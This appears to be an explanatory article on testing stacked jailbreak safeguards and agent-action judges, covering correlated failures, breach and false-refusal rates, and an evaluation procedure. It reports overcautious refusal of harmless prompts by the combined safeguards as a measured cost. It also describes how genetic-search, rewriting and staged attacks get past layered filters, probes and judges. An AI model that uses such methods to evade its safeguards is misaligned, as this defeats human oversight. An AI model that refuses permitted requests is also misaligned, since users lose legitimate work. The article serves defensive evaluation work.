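| Assembled stack | One attack on the whole system | How often does an attacker beat the system? |

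The joint-breach formula needs the same-prompt figures. Suppose an attacker can beat both a likelihood filter and a guard model on each of 100 requests, but needs a different prompt for each safeguard. The same-request rate is then 100%, while the same-prompt rate is zero. Neither rate shows whether the combined safeguards would fail, because the attacker may still find a new prompt that beats both. Safeguards also run in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work measured the same-request rate but described it as failure on the same inputs.

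### How much two runs of one attack agree

In the same-request test, the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This suggests shared blind spots, but an attack may also succeed against both safeguards because the target model answers the request easily. To check this, the researchers compared three runs of the attack on the undefended model. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62.

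No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded this level. The two probes had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.026 above the average for the undefended model. That model's three values spread over 0.094. The safeguards were still far from independent, but the experiment could not attribute their joint failures to anything the safeguards had in common.

Much of the correlation came from differences among the requests, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would predict. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

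The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't show that the other safeguards complemented it. The guard model had a breach rate of 3% and the likelihood filter had one of 72%, and with those rates their correlation of 0.11 is about the highest possible. On nearly every request where an attack beat the guard model, a different prompt beat the filter.

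### What each safeguard contributed

The researchers used two main kinds of attack. One was a genetic search over fluent text, which tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other used a language model to rewrite prompts based on the target's replies, and it tried 24. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B. For its last column, the researchers ran 800 prompts from the genetic searches through every safeguard and the undefended model.

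| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting model | Prompts out of 800 that drew the undefended model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 800 |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 800 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 793 |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 800 |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 770 |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 3 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 0 |
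| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 14 |

Four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect. Two of these, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, blocked no prompts, so both reproduced the undefended model's results. Their same-prompt correlation was therefore exactly 1, which could look like proof of a shared weakness to an evaluator who hadn't run the same prompts through the undefended model.

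The guard model looked like the only safeguard worth keeping after the genetic search, but the rewriting attack then beat it on 19% of attempts with a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the other 81% failed. However, the rewriting attack also failed on 78% of attempts against the undefended model, so the guard model may have given hardly any protection. This comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because attacks on a safeguard started from prompts already optimized on the undefended model. The refusal prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the genetic search but was the best safeguard against the rewriting attack.

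A high block rate can be equally misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

### Attacking the assembled stack

A builder who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that an attacker will beat the combined system on the requests where every safeguard failed individually. The researchers compared this prediction with the results of genetic-search attacks on the combined systems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on Vicuna-7B.

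| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Both probes | 67 | 75 | 73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67 | 76 | 73 |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 59 | 66 | 65 |
| All six safeguards except the guard model | 47 | 57 | 65 |
| All seven | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying the two filters' breach rates predicts that attackers would get past both 53% of the time. Accounting for the filters' measured correlation of 0.60 raises the prediction to 65%, as in the table, but attackers succeeded 72% of the time. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack beat its strongest member by about 7 points, less than half of the 17 points predicted from the separate tests.

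Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. For the pairs, random variation in the search could explain most of it. Two runs on the undefended model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The prediction would therefore fall 7 points below the 74% success rate even with no safeguards, close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs. Whatever the cause, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look safer than it was. On Llama-2, the predicted success rate against the six-member stack was 1.3%, and the measured rate was 6.3%.

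Even these attacks ran a single search against the whole stack. McKenzie and colleagues instead attacked the layers in stages and reached a 71% success rate.

### The cost in false refusals

Correlation helps the builder with false refusals, because safeguards that refuse the same harmless prompts refuse fewer in total than safeguards that refuse different ones. Vicuna-7B alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones. With one safeguard added, the rate ranged from 8% for either text filter to 39% for the refusal prompt.

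| Estimate for all seven safeguards | Matched harmless prompts | Separate over-refusal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that at least one safeguard refused in its own test | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The safeguards refused some of the same prompts, so the total should have been only 60%. But together they also refused 23 prompts that none had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the target generates its answer, so combining them can produce refusals that neither causes separately. Chance in the attack search cannot explain the extra refusals, because the harmless prompts involved no search.

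Builders often have only an estimate of how their layers behave together. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes seven layers for government chatbots, assumed that the layers err independently and calculated a false-refusal rate of 7.8%. Its designers considered this unacceptable, so they made a single flag raise a risk score instead of blocking the request, which brought their estimate below 3%. A softer rule like this may well reduce false refusals, but the Vicuna result shows why builders need to test the estimate on the assembled system.

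### Whether a different kind of safeguard helps

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single-turn jailbreaks on two small models from 2023. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. The stack combined 174 hand-written text rules with four language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The test set had 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that the safeguards should have blocked.

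| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

By the joint-breach formula, the two judges' misses correlate at about 0.43. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

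Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2, and two equally accurate layers that always miss the same actions give n = 1. Any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together to only 1.65. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, added no more diversity than another Anthropic model.

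Studies of language models that grade answers also find heavy overlap among these judges. Nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), and ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the others. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. The original rules had caught 17 to 28 of the actions each group missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

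These results favor combining different mechanisms, but nobody in this test was trying to evade the rules. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set on cloud and infrastructure work, which they had not been written to cover. On another research team's set of risky commands, the failures of the rule-and-judge pairs were about midway between full overlap and independence. Yang also had too few joint misses to establish independence statistically.

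In the Vicuna tests, the token-anomaly filter was the only safeguard that used no model, and it stopped almost nothing once attackers searched for fluent text. A safeguard with a different mechanism may therefore help a lot against ordinary mistakes and known attacks but little against an attacker who adapts to it. *Content Safety Filters* reports that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique it evaluated. However, those attacks targeted the language model's own safety training, and an attacker who also targets the filters may do better.

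### A procedure for an evaluator

The two sets of measurements suggest the following order of work:

1. **Define a breach.** Decide in advance whether passing a case to a human reviewer counts as stopping it. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if it does and 9.8% if it doesn't.
2. **Test the model without safeguards.** Run both attacks and harmless prompts. If the attack almost never succeeds or the model already refuses most harmless prompts, the test can't show what the safeguards add. Llama-2 alone refused half of the matched harmless prompts.
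3. **Repeat the undefended attack at least three times.** The correlation between runs is the level that a pair of safeguards has to exceed. On Llama-2, the first two runs correlated at 0.50, but the average over all three pairs of runs was only 0.30.
4. **Attack each safeguard, then exchange the prompts.** Run every successful prompt through every safeguard and through the undefended model. Remove safeguards that change nothing under any of the attacks, and count joint breaches among the rest.
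5. **Separate the results by type of attack.** The weakest type matters more than the average, because an attacker can use it every time.
6. **Attack the assembled stack.** Use at least two kinds of attack, report their budgets, and compare the result with the strongest safeguard alone under the same attacks.
7. **Send harmless prompts through the assembled stack.** Use more than one source. The middle-layer probe, set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts.
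8. **Check the grader and the model versions.** The automated grader in the Vicuna study declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found that 167 of them were breaches. In the agent study, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches.

Attacking every combination of safeguards is rarely practical, since seven safeguards can form 127 combinations even if order is ignored. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes narrowing the choice by selecting the best defenses at each stage of the system, then testing combinations across stages. But selecting on individual strength can discard a useful layer. In Yang's study, a blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had let through.

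Joint failure is hardest to measure when no attack gets past all the safeguards. None of 300 attempts succeeded against Llama-2 with all seven safeguards in place. Even if the attempts were independent, this would rule out only success rates above about 1.5% with 99% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 4,600 attempts without a breach, by the calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give for safety systems. Even then, the result would hold only for attackers who choose the same mix of attacks.
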